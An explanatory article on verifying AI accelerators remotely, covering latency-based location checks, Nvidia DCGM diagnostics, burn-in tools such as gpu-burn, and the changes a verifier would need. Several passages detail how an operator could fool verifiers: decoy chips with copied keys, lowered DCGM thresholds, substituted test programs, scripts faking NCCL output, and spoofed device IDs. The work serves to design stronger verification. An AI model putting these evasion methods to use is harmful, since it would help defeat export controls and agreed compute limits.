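# Using accelerator diagnostics and burn-in benchmarks to verify AI chips

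## What a test of a working accelerator must establish

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. People still call Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators GPUs because they grew out of graphics processors. The largest models need thousands of accelerators, and several kinds of outsider want to keep track of these chips. The United States restricts exports of the most capable ones to China and wants to know whether chips licensed for one country have moved to another. A customer who rents an accelerator by the hour wants to get the chip model named on the bill. States that agreed to limit AI development would have to account for each other's large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this last problem at length. In each case, a verifier checks the chips from outside, while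 an operator holds and runs them and may wish to deceive the verifier.

Remote checks usually rest on attestation, in which a device sends evidence of what it is and what state it is in, normally signed with a secret key held in the device. The signature identifies the key but doesn't show that a complete, working accelerator holds it. Data centres already have software that might show this: diagnostics, benchmarks and burn-in tests (heavy loads that run for hours or days to expose early failures). The remote location check best illustrates what such software would have to prove, because its logic is simple and the gap in it is easy to see.

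### How a remote location check works

The verifier sets up a landmark, a server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, a random value used only once. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature with the matching public key and records how long the exchange took. Because each nonce is new, the operator cannot record a valid reply and replay it later. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes the same precaution in a system for renting out untrusted machines, where every round of attestation begins with a fresh nonce.

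The elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the greatest possible distance in kilometres as 200 times the one-way travel time in milliseconds. Each millisecond of round trip allows 100 km, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. Each landmark's measurement gives a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

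With enough landmarks the overlap can be small. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented an Nvidia B200 and timed its host machine from 169 measurement probes around the world. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the host within 79 km of it. After they discarded one probe with an impossible reading, the other 168 placed the host within 44 km of the data centre that the provider had named. (They timed the host's network port. No key on the chip took part.)

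A fast reply shows that the responder is near, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply shows very little, because an operator can always add delay. The maximum distance that a verifier infers from the delay also depends on the signal speed it assumes. IAPS considered using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no operator could beat, but found from trials with real network timings that honest chips would then often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time. If the verifier instead calibrates on ordinary internet traffic, an operator with a private fibre line, which is faster than the public routes, could pass the check from farther away than the verifier calculates.

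The method is still cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It reports that a rudimentary version has already run on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a US House committee passed in March 2026, would require some form of location check on exported accelerators.

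### What the signature leaves open

Strictly, the procedure locates a key. The verifier has to assume that the key has stayed inside its chip to infer where the accelerator is, and also that the rest of the chip works to infer where useful computing power is.

The first assumption fails if the operator carries out an identity transplant, meaning the use of one chip's key or identifiers in or through another device. Avellar and Grunewald describe the crudest version, in which operators strip the serial number from one chip and attach it to another. Transplanting the key itself is far harder because Nvidia keeps it on the die, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats extraction as the main security problem of such schemes. Signing a nonce takes so little computation that an inexpensive processor with a copied key could sit beside the landmark and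 respond in time. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) describe an operator moving the real chip away and leaving a decoy to answer the challenges. A decoy is any cheaper, broken or absent device that answers checks in place of the accelerator it is supposed to be.

The second assumption can fail even when the key is still in place. Signing uses only a tiny part of the chip, so an accelerator with faulty memory, or with many of its arithmetic units disabled, might still start up far enough to sign. The landmark would then record a healthy H100 at the right distance. This may not matter much for export enforcement, because the broken chip is still in the permitted country. It matters a good deal to a customer who pays for capacity, or to a verifier counting how much computing power a state has declared.

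Operators go to some trouble to fool inspectors, if US prosecutors are right. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia accelerators to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as the supposed end user. The indictment alleges that the defendants sent the machines on to China and filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. It also alleges that surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes before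 a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The charges against the other two defendants are unproven. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies them (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Super Micro is not a defendant.

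Dummies of this kind would have failed any electronic check, because a box that does not work cannot sign a nonce. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should probe equipment to verify that it is operational, and they suggest attestation from a powered-on chip as stronger confirmation than a serial number. Attestation would expose the replicas in the indictment, but not a replica with a small working computer and a stolen key inside. Their recommendation also leaves "operational" undefined, and a definition has to start from what an accelerator contains.

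### The parts that a test can exercise

Most of an accelerator's silicon does arithmetic. Nvidia groups the arithmetic units into blocks called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, and Alpay and Alpay counted 132 of them on an H200, a close relative of the H100. The usual measure of their speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Nvidia rates the H200 at roughly 990 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number formats common in AI training. The main operation in AI training and in most GPU stress tests is general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations. For n = 16,384, that is 8.8 trillion operations, which would take about 9 milliseconds at the rated speed and somewhat longer in real programs.

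The arithmetic units draw data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory in the same package as the processor. Memory has a capacity in gigabytes (GB) and a speed, or bandwidth, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). An H200 has 141 GB of HBM with a rated bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, so it can read its entire memory in about 30 milliseconds. Capacity and bandwidth are expensive to imitate. A consumer graphics card may have respectable arithmetic units but only a fraction of the H200's memory.

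A test must also establish that the accelerator's links to other chips work. Large models do not fit on one accelerator, and the chips in a training cluster exchange results constantly. Nvidia's direct connection, NVLink, carries 900 GB/s per H200, counting both directions. An accelerator with dead links can pass every test that runs on it alone and still be useless for training a large model.

### Six requirements

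A challenge workload is a computation that a verifier sets and times to learn whether a real accelerator of the claimed type is running it. Diagnostics and benchmarks were not designed as challenge workloads, but they must meet the same six requirements if a verifier uses them that way.

1. The input must be unpredictable. Tee and Happel point out that if a test always has the same answer, the operator can store it after the first round, move the chip and resend the stored answer for ever. Fresh inputs prevent this only if the possible inputs are too many to work through in advance.

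2. The verifier must be able to check the answer. A report that reads "pass" is useless here, because any computer can print the word. The product of two random matrices is much better. To check a claimed product C of matrices A and B, the verifier can multiply C by a random vector and compare the result with A times (B times the vector). For the matrices above this takes under 2 billion operations in place of 8.8 trillion, well within reach of a laptop. The complication is rounding: chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results, so the verifier has to allow a tolerance.

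3. Something must tie the answer to the device key. It is not enough for the chip to sign the answer, since an operator could compute it on a borrowed accelerator and hand it to the decoy for signature. Either the chip must refuse to sign results that it did not compute itself, or the answer must carry some physical trace of the chip that the verifier can compare with an enrolment baseline, a set of measurements taken while the chip was known to be genuine.

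4. The time limit must be one that no cheaper substitute can meet. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has a rated speed of about 125 trillion FLOP/s and would need some 70 milliseconds for the multiplication that takes an H200 nine. A hundred such multiplications in a row stretch the gap to about six seconds, which no network delay could hide. Speed alone does not expose one real accelerator that answers for several missing ones in turn, so the verifier also has to challenge all the chips at once.

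5. The test must cover the whole chip. The B200 consists of two dies in one package, with 74 SMs on each, and a workload that ran on one die would miss half the processor. Similarly, a test that fills 10 GB of memory is no evidence about the other 131 GB of an H200.

6. The cost must be tolerable. While an accelerator runs a test it does not earn money. Tee and Happel's test takes about 2.9 seconds, a negligible part of a day, whereas a burn-in can take the chip out of service for days.

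The requirements conflict with each other, and the fourth is particularly hard to reconcile with the location check. Suppose a test lasts 2.9 seconds and honest chips vary by 1 per cent. The verifier must then accept replies up to 29 milliseconds late, which at 100 km per millisecond of round trip means 2,900 km of uncertainty about where the chip is. Tee and Happel warn of this problem and add that an operator might gain more time by overclocking the chip or optimising the test code. Longer tests are better at exposing slow substitutes but locate the chip less precisely. The verifier could use a short signed reply to check location and a separate long workload to check the hardware, but it would then need to know that the same chip did both, which depends entirely on the third requirement.

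How strictly a verifier should apply the six requirements depends on the operator. IAPS borrows a three-level scale of how adversarial operators are. Minimally adversarial operators, such as US technology companies, spend little on cheating and are very afraid of being caught. Covertly adversarial operators will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught, and the conduct alleged in the Super Micro indictment seems to fit this level. Openly adversarial operators, such as rogue states, spend heavily and do not mind being caught. A test with a fixed input might be good enough for the first group but worthless against the third.

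### Why existing tests are worth considering

A purpose-built test could be designed to meet all six requirements, but somebody would have to write it, try to defeat it, fix its weaknesses and persuade operators to run it on machines that hold valuable models and data. Baker and colleagues expect verification through on-chip features or attached devices to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Avellar and Grunewald, who looked for methods that could work within about a year, favour those that rely on existing technology and private companies, because the US export-control agency is short of money and staff.

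Data centres already have diagnostics, burn-in tests and benchmarks installed, and operators trust these tools because they chose them. Operators already run them because accelerators fail. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs per year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. These tests load the arithmetic units, the memory and often the links much harder than computing a signature does, so they cover much more of the chip than attestation. But their developers wrote them for an operator who wants to find its own faulty chips and gains nothing by faking the result.

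## Nvidia's DCGM diagnostics

Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is Nvidia's software for managing its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia lists health monitoring, alerts, power management and diagnostics among its functions. Most of the time, DCGM reads sensors and error counters while ordinary jobs run. The diagnostics instead give the accelerator a known task, load it heavily and check whether it can handle the load. Nvidia's *Diagnostics* recommends a quick run before a server accepts work, a medium run after a job has failed, and a long run before a server returns to service.

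Nvidia's *DCGM Diagnostics* says that the tests are not comprehensive and do not replace the company's separate tools for diagnosing faulty cards. Nvidia's *Diagnostic Plugins* says that a pass applies only to the checks the test performed and "is not a general statement that the GPU is healthy".

### The four levels

An operator picks a level from 1 to 4. Each level repeats the tests of the levels below it and adds longer ones. Nvidia gives these run times for servers with GPUs of the Hopper generation, to which the H100 and H200 belong:

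| Level | Tests it adds | Time with 4 GPUs | Time with 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software checks | under 2.5 seconds | under 2.5 seconds |
| 2 | PCIe and NVLink, memory, memory bandwidth | under 2.5 minutes | under 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | Diagnostic, targeted stress, targeted power, NVBandwidth, NCCL | under 10 minutes | under 35 minutes |
| 4 | Memtest, pulse | under 45 minutes | under 2.25 hours |

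Level 1 puts no load on the chip. It checks that the driver libraries load, that the operating system lets programs reach the GPU, that no other job is using it, and that the GPU has no memory repairs pending. A GPU could pass even if most of its arithmetic units didn't work. Level 1 is the default in Facebook Research's *diag*, a health-check command built on DCGM. *diag* also lets the operator skip whole categories of test. An operator's log of DCGM passes may therefore come entirely from tests that ran no heavy computation.

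The times grow faster than the number of GPUs, probably because some of the link tests run on one pair of GPUs at a time. Going from four GPUs to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28, a factor of 4.7, and raises the limit for level 2 by a factor of 4.2.

### What the tests compute and measure

Three of the tests load the arithmetic units, all with GEMM. The one Nvidia calls "diagnostic" multiplies large matrices for three minutes by default, in whichever of the 64-, 32- and 16-bit formats the GPU supports. At the same time, it writes values across the memory and reads them back. According to Nvidia's *Diagnostic Plugin*, a GPU fails if a computed value differs from the expected one or is not a number, or if the GPU has an uncorrectable memory error or overheats. The test ignores speed by default, but an optional setting compares each GPU with the average of all the GPUs under test,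 so that a tolerance of 0.20 fails any GPU below 80 per cent of the average. Even with this setting on, a server with eight accelerators of the wrong model would pass, because all eight would run at similar speeds.

The targeted stress test measures speed. It queues matrix multiplications for 30 seconds and adjusts the load towards a target rate in GFLOP/s (billions of floating-point operations per second). The GPU passes if it achieves at least 95 per cent of the target. The targeted power test also multiplies matrices, on all the GPUs at once for two minutes, but it measures power draw. Nvidia found by experiment which matrix sizes push a GPU close to its thermal design power, the most heat its cooling has to handle. The GPU passes if it draws at least 75 per cent of the target power. A GPU fails either test if it overheats or has an unrecoverable memory error.

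The memory test fills 75 per cent of the GPU's memory with a fixed byte, reads it back, and repeats this with other bytes. Nvidia's *GPU Memory Plugin* lists the sequence as all zeros, 10101010, 01010101, all ones, and all zeros again. The GPU passes if every byte reads back as written, regardless of speed.

A separate test measures memory bandwidth with STREAM, a long-established benchmark. Nvidia's *Memory Bandwidth Plugin* describes the operation, TRIAD, in which the GPU computes a = b + q × c element by element for three long arrays a, b and c and a constant q. Each element needs two reads, one write and hardly any arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. The test tries several access patterns and compares the fastest result with a minimum in megabytes per second. The arrays fill at most 756 MB, under 1 per cent of an 80 GB card, which is enough to measure bandwidth but not to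 check the card's capacity.

Memtest, which runs at level 4, looks for subtler memory faults and fails the run if it finds any error. It offers eleven methods and by default alternates two of them for ten minutes. One fills a 1 MB block with random numbers and tests the rest of the memory with those numbers and their complements (every bit flipped). The other sweeps a random pattern through the whole memory 1,000 times at the highest bandwidth it can reach. Among the methods that are off by default, the "bit fade" test writes a pattern, waits a minute and looks for bits that have changed, and the address check writes each memory location's own address into it.

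The PCIe test measures bandwidth and delay between the GPU and the host processor, and between pairs of GPUs, over NVLink if they have it. It also counts replays, which are transmissions that the link had to repeat, and fails a GPU with more than 80. Its default speed limits are very loose. The minimum bandwidth is zero and the maximum delay is 100,000 microseconds, whereas Nvidia's sample output shows a delay of 0.8 microseconds from GPU to host.

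NVBandwidth measures the same kind of copying more carefully. According to Nvidia, the tool makes the GPU wait in a loop until every copy is queued, so that the time spent issuing commands does not distort the result. DCGM reports the speeds, but Nvidia does not list a low speed among the documented failures for this test. A run fails if the program is missing, the GPU is already busy copying, or an error occurs.

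GPUs in a training job use the NCCL library to combine their results. DCGM runs a separately installed NCCL test program on the GPUs of one server. According to Nvidia's *NCCL Tests Plugin*, the GPUs pass if the program exits normally and reports success on two checks, one for data written out of bounds and one for average bandwidth. The plugin does not support tests across several servers, so it does not test the network that connects the servers in a training cluster.

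The pulse test stresses power delivery by rapidly switching heavy work on and off, which makes the current into the board spike. Nvidia checked the test's patterns on oscilloscopes. A pass should mean that every pattern ran to the end without a reported error. However, Nvidia's *Pulse Test Diagnostic* cautions that in DCGM version 4.6 the overall result can remain "pass" or "skip" after the workload has reported an error, so even an honest operator has to read the messages under the overall result.

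### An A100 against the H100's thresholds

Nvidia's manual gives a sample configuration for the H100 80GB PCIe, the plug-in card version of the H100, that helps in judging whether the pass marks could identify a model. It sets the targeted-stress rate at 15,375 GFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), the minimum memory bandwidth at 1,230,000 MB/s and the power target at 350 W. With the default pass marks, a card must reach 14,606 GFLOP/s (95% of the target rate), 1.23 TB/s (terabytes per second) and 262.5 W (75% of the power target).

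The A100 80GB PCIe, the equivalent card from the previous generation, is an obvious decoy. The table compares the pass marks with Nvidia's ratings for both cards.

| Test | Needed to pass | H100 PCIe rating | A100 80GB PCIe rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted stress (FP32) | 14.6 trillion FLOP/s | about 51 trillion | 19.5 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.23 TB/s | about 2.0 TB/s | about 1.9 TB/s |
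| Targeted power | 262.5 W | 350 W | 300 W |
| Memory | 75% of the card's memory | 60 of 80 GB | 60 of 80 GB |

The A100's rated specifications exceed every threshold. To pass, it would have to reach 75 per cent of its rated speed, 64 per cent of its rated bandwidth and 88 per cent of its power limit. The power threshold leaves the least margin, but the targeted-power workload is designed to push a GPU towards its power limit, so a healthy A100 should meet it.

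Ratings are peaks, however, and real programs run below them. The H100's target is less than a third of its rating. Nvidia may have set the target low, in which case an H100 with two-thirds of its arithmetic units dead might still pass. Or the test program may be slow, since Nvidia mentions an allowance for time spent moving data, and 15,375 GFLOP/s may be close to what a healthy H100 achieves in it. An A100 running the same program might then miss the target, but the operator could run a faster matrix multiplication on the A100 and report that rate instead. One value in the sample does appear to be left over from the A100. The sample gives the first-level cache as 192 KB for each streaming multiprocessor, which is the A100's size, while the H100 has 256 KB.

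Some consumer cards would do well too. Nvidia rates its GeForce RTX 5090 at about 105 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, 1.79 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 575 W of power, so on paper it exceeds all three pass marks despite having only 32 GB of memory. The memory test would not reveal the missing 48 GB, because it uses 75 per cent of the card's own memory. Nvidia supports only level 1 of the diagnostics on most consumer cards, but this restriction is in software that the operator runs.

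The example comes from a manual, and the file that ships with a given release of DCGM may hold other values. DCGM would also not normally test an A100 against these thresholds. Nvidia's *Diagnostic Configuration File* explains that DCGM selects the entry by PCI device ID, a model number that the card reports to the host (2331 for this H100), and ignores the model name written in the file. An unmodified A100 reports its own number, so DCGM applies the A100 thresholds. To pass an A100 off as an H100, the operator would have to make it report 2331 or change what DCGM does with the number it reads, which would be an identity transplant that requires no stolen key.

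These lenient thresholds are reasonable for Nvidia's purpose, because strict ones would cause healthy cards to be taken out of service. Healthy cards can still fail, however. Dell's *PowerEdge* describes two server models in which Nvidia's A2 GPU may fail the targeted-power test because Dell deliberately limits the card's power to suit the server.

### Who produces the result

Even with stricter thresholds, the check of whether the GPU had met them would still run on the operator's own computer. DCGM runs on each server as a service called the host engine. When somebody requests a diagnostic, the host engine starts a second program, which loads the tests, runs them and collects the results. Two environment variables set the folders where the host engine and the second program look for these files, so an operator could substitute altered copies of the second program or the tests.

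Often the operator would not need to alter any program. DCGM takes each threshold from the first of these sources that supplies it: the command line, the operator's configuration file, Nvidia's packaged file, or a fallback inside the test. The fallbacks are 100 GFLOP/s for targeted stress, which an ordinary laptop processor can reach, and 100 MB/s for memory bandwidth, which is slower than many hard disks. An operator can set any threshold that low with a single command. Other options make DCGM ignore chosen error codes or run the diagnostic on a list of fake GPUs, though Nvidia reserves the fake-GPU option for internal testing.

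The size of the bandwidth test is also adjustable, from 756 MB down to 6 MB. The H100 has 50 MB of second-level cache on the processor, so at the smallest setting the arrays would fit in the cache, and the test would probably measure the cache's speed instead of the HBM's.

The NCCL test shows most clearly that Nvidia meant to guard against other users of the machine rather than the operator. The operator gives DCGM the path to the test program, and DCGM assesses the links from that program's output. A short script that printed the two expected lines and exited normally should pass on a server with no working NVLink. To prevent tampering when DCGM runs with administrator rights, Nvidia requires that the program belong to the administrator and that no other user have permission to change it. This doesn't protect a verifier from the operator, because the operator is the administrator.

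The operator can also compile DCGM from source, following instructions in the readme file of Nvidia's published code. Nvidia calls DCGM "open-core", meaning that it publishes the foundations but keeps parts such as the diagnostics and tests proprietary. Keeping the tests' code secret does not help if the operator can change the program that reports their results.

A verifier could still receive results from a distance. The DCGM command can connect to a host engine on another machine, and it can return results as text or in JSON, a format that other programs can read. Nvidia's *Diagnostics* describes the contents as statuses, messages and error codes. Some tests add measurements, such as link speeds. But Nvidia documents no field for a verifier's nonce and no signature on the result, and a verifier does not receive the matrices that the GPU multiplied or any digest of them (a short fingerprint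 calculated from the data). DCGM does write an encrypted debug log. Encryption may keep the operator from reading the log, but it does not prove that a GPU produced what is in it. (Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which makes use of DCGM and deals in signed health reports, is a separate case.)

### Inputs, timing and coverage

Even if a verifier could be sure that the operator ran an unaltered copy of DCGM, the tests would make a poor challenge workload, because most of their inputs are fixed or outside the verifier's control.

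The memory test uses the same five published byte values on every run. Nvidia's descriptions of the GEMM tests omit how the tests fill their matrices, and the settings listed for the diagnostic, targeted-stress and targeted-power tests include no seed, the starting number from which a program generates "random" data. A fixed seed produces the same data on every run, which leaves a test open to stored answers. A verifier should assume that the matrices repeat. An older version of Nvidia's *Pulse Test Diagnostic* gives the pulse test's default seed as 0xDEADCAFE, but the current description no longer lists it.

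Memtest uses random patterns, and Nvidia states that one of the test's methods draws a different sequence on every pass. This helps find faults, because more patterns expose more of the ways memory can fail. The randomness does not help a verifier, who neither chooses nor sees the random numbers and learns only that the test passed.

DCGM also handles time in the wrong way for a remote check. A challenge workload fixes the amount of work and measures how long it takes, whereas DCGM's targeted stress test runs for 30 seconds on any GPU and reports how much work the GPU did. Only the server's own software measures that rate. The verifier's clock would show about 30 seconds whether the server used an H100, an A100 or a script that waits for 30 seconds and prints a number.

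The operator could also hide missing servers by running the tests on one healthy server and submitting the output repeatedly with different serial numbers. The verifier cannot easily prevent this, because these diagnostics cover a single server at a time (Nvidia has a separate module for tests across servers) and their results carry no chip-specific trace.

DCGM's main strength is how much of the chip it covers. A level 3 run exercises the arithmetic units, the memory, the link to the host, the links between GPUs and the power supply. Its coverage has two gaps that matter for AI. By default, the memory test skips a quarter of the memory, or 20 GB on an 80 GB card, although other tests cover more. The larger gap is in testing tensor cores, the matrix multiplication units that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. Nvidia rates the H100 PCIe's tensor cores at about 756 trillion FLOP/s in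 16-bit formats, roughly 50 times the FP32 target in the targeted stress test. By default, the diagnostic test explicitly requests tensor cores only on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and newer chips. An H100 with damaged tensor cores might therefore do well in the speed test and be nearly useless for training.

How long DCGM takes depends on which tests the verifier wants. It can run a single test by name, so the targeted stress test alone takes little more than 30 seconds. A full level 3 run can take 35 minutes on an eight-GPU server, about 700 times as long as Tee and Happel's 2.9-second test, and the operator must first clear the server of other work. That interruption is acceptable after a repair but too long for a frequent check.

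### What a verifier would have to add

The verifier would have to supply the inputs. It could send a nonce, which the GPU would use as the seed for its matrices. The verifier could generate the same matrices from the nonce, so it would not have to send gigabytes of data. Adding a seed would be a small change, because the old pulse test already accepted one as a setting.

The GPU would then have to return something that depends on the result. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows, the size in the H100 sample, takes 1.1 trillion operations and produces 67 million numbers, or 268 MB in FP32. Returning all of that for every multiplication is impractical, but the GPU could return a digest of only a few dozen bytes. DCGM's old pulse test had something close to this, a setting for checking its results by CRC, which is a simple kind of checksum. A CRC catches accidental errors, but the verifier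 would need a cryptographic digest to prevent an operator from forging a match.

Digests make the rounding problem worse, because a difference in the last bit of one number changes the whole digest. The verifier could keep a GPU of the same model with the same software and recompute everything. Alternatively, the GPU could commit to its result with a digest built row by row. The verifier would then request a few random rows and recompute them, allowing a tolerance. One row takes about 134 million operations, which is trivial for a laptop. If the operator faked a tenth of the rows, checking 50 random rows would miss the fraud about once in 200 runs.

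The thresholds would have to distinguish between chip models, not just detect faults. Memory bandwidth can't separate the H100 PCIe from the A100 because the two cards differ by only a few per cent. Their FP32 speeds differ more, at 51 trillion and 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, but the A100's tensor cores can multiply 32-bit numbers at reduced precision at a rated 156 trillion FLOP/s, so the verifier would have to check the precision of the answers strictly. Testing the tensor cores directly is safer. At their rated speeds, the H100 PCIe would take at least 1.5 seconds to do a thousand multiplications of the size above in a 16-bit format, and the A100 at least 3.5 seconds. Even at two-thirds of its rated speed, the H100 would finish in 2.2 seconds, well before an A100 running at full speed. To stop the operator from dividing the work among several A100s, each multiplication should take its seed from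 the digest of the previous one.

No single threshold would work for every pair of models. The H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as the full-power server version of the H100 but different memory, so only a test of memory capacity or bandwidth could tell them apart. For AI work, the H800, which Nvidia made for China under earlier export rules, differs from the H100 mainly in NVLink speed. A verifier would need to know which substitute it suspects and test a feature on which that substitute is worse.

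Tying the test result to the device key is the hardest addition, because DCGM runs on the host. If the chip signed DCGM's output, it would be signing text supplied by the operator's software. Running the test and signing its digest inside the chip requires new firmware or protected code on the GPU, and changing DCGM's configuration or reporting would not be enough.

After these changes, little of DCGM would remain in the part of the test that establishes proof. The multiplication routines come from cuBLAS, Nvidia's general mathematics library, which any test could call directly. DCGM would contribute practical knowledge of which matrix sizes drive a GPU to full power, which patterns reveal bad memory, and how to watch for overheating during a run. The address check in memtest could be particularly useful. A card that reported more memory than it had would have to use the same physical location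 for two addresses, and one of them would read back wrongly. Nvidia reports that the check takes less than a second on an A100 with 40 GB.

An honest operator could also keep using DCGM to find faulty cards, and repair them before a verifier's challenge. If a card failed the challenge anyway, DCGM's detailed error codes would help the two sides find out whether a hardware fault was the cause, provided that the verifier could watch the operator repeat the test.

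## Burn-in and fleet acceptance tests

Operators also use DCGM as part of a longer routine of tests before a new server does paid work. They run new servers under heavy load for a day or more and send those that fail for repair. This period suits a verifier because the chips have only just left the manufacturer and the operator has already set aside the time for testing.

*Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026) explains the use of burn-in at Crusoe, a cloud provider. Some faults are obvious because the GPU does not start, but others appear only under sustained heat and electrical load. A training job usually stops when any of its servers fails, so one missed fault can halt work on all of them. *Fault-tolerant training*, from the cloud provider Nebius, cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384.

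Manufacturers test their products too, but not always under the conditions that cause problems later. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes A100 servers at Microsoft that slowed down only when the GPUs computed and communicated at the same time. Tests of each alone showed nothing wrong. Microsoft's data centres in the tropics also had 35 times as many network links with high error rates as those at higher latitudes.

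### From the factory to the customer

Nebius first tests each server at the factory that assembles it, using gpu-burn (an open-source stress program), sudden surges of power, a DCGM run of 8 to 12 hours and several benchmarks. After delivery, Nebius repeats much of this and adds Nvidia's field diagnostics before it connects the server to the cluster. It then tests the virtual machines that customers will use. Finally, it runs Linpack, a supercomputing benchmark, on groups of 8, 16 and 32 servers and allows less than 1 per cent variation in their performance.

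CoreWeave, a third provider, publishes how long some of its acceptance steps take. A technician inspects each delivered server and confirms that it contains the right GPUs. Firmware upgrades then take one to two hours. Next, the server stays switched on for a period while software monitors it for hardware and network alerts. It then goes through 24 hours of burn-in and chip-level tests of computing, memory and links. A server that passes waits in a pool until a customer needs it. If it later develops a fault, it must pass the tests again before returning to the pool. A server that comes back from repair by the manufacturer starts again with the technician's inspection.

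The tests in AMD's guide for customers accepting new clusters take longer. Those for a single server add up to about 34 hours, including 12 hours of Linpack and 8 hours of memory testing. The guide adds 24-hour training runs with models such as Llama 3.1 70B and 10 hours of communication tests across the whole cluster.

### The programs that supply the load

gpu-burn has only about a thousand lines of core code. OpenStack's *Hardware Burn-in* lists it among the standard tools that OpenStack, a widely used cloud system, can run automatically on new servers. Librant (2024), in *【cuda 编程】gpu_burn 源码解析*, goes through the code.

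The gpu-burn program fills two matrices, each with 8,192 rows and columns, with pseudo-random numbers between 0 and 10. It copies them to the GPU and multiplies them repeatedly, storing each product separately, until the products fill about 90 per cent of the free memory. An 80 GB card holds more than 260 copies of the 268 MB product. A small program on the GPU then compares the copies and counts the elements that differ. This cycle repeats for ten seconds by default, or for an hour in the example in Debian's *gpu-burn* (2024). Meanwhile, the screen shows the speed, error count and temperature.

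gpu-burn repeats the same matrix multiplication and compares the results, which is an efficient way to find a chip that makes occasional mistakes. The test doesn't need a known correct answer, because a healthy GPU should get the same product every time. But a GPU that made the same mistake every time would also pass. gpu-burn prints the speed but sets no minimum, so a V100 passes as easily as an H100.

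gpu-burn always uses 10 as its random-number seed, which makes it a weak challenge workload. With the same C library, every run on every machine multiplies the same two matrices, so anyone can compute the product in advance. A verifier could replace the seed with a nonce by changing one line, but all 260 products would still be identical, and an operator could multiply once and copy the result. To prevent this, each multiplication would have to depend on the one before it. The operator can also use a command-line option to replace the comparison program with one that reports zero errors whatever the GPU did. gpu-burn also covers less of the chip than DCGM, since it uses the tensor cores only on request and doesn't test the links between GPUs.

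Nvidia's field diagnostics are a separate, proprietary package. Dell recommends them as a more in-depth test if an operator still suspects a fault after running DCGM. They run offline. *HGX Field Diagnostic Tool Usage/Examples*, a set of notes from the server builder Exxact, includes a script that unloads the GPU driver first, so ordinary jobs cannot use the GPUs during the test. In one of Exxact's examples, the tool correctly identified only two of a server's eight GPUs.

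Nvidia already uses these diagnostics to assess GPUs remotely. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023) asks customers to include the diagnostic log when they request to return a faulty GPU, and treats a pass as a sign that the hardware is in good condition. The log comes from the customer's own machine, but Nvidia risks little by relying on it because, unlike a remote verifier, it receives the card and can test it again.

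AMD's equivalent is the ROCm Validation Suite (ROCm is AMD's software for GPU computing). AMD's *User guide* describes five levels of stress and separate configuration files for different GPU models. One module runs GEMM in 64-, 32- and 16-bit formats and reports the peak speed. Another, according to AMD's *ROCmValidationSuite Modules*, switches all the GPUs between GEMM and idling simultaneously, so that their power draw jumps together. According to AMD's *System Validation*, only two of the modules it describes give a pass or fail, while the others just print their measurements. Measurements would be more useful to a verifier than a pass or fail, because it could apply its own limits to them.

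### How Microsoft learned its pass marks

Different programs fall short of a GPU's rated speed by different amounts, so Microsoft's SuperBench software derives its limits from the servers' measured performance.

When a new cluster is ready, SuperBench runs the full set of benchmarks on every server and compares the servers' results on each benchmark. It compares whole distributions where it can, because an average may hide occasional slowdowns. It takes the result most similar to all the others as the reference and excludes any server whose similarity to that reference is 95 per cent or less. It repeats both steps with the remaining servers until it excludes no more. For a benchmark that yields a single number, this roughly means a server fails if it is more than 5 per cent slower than the typical one.

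A verifier could use the same method but would have to set the limits using chips it knew to be genuine. If the limits came from the cluster being checked, and most of its servers held a slower chip than the operator claimed, the slower chip would become the standard. Later tests also count only results below the reference, so a server that beats it always passes.

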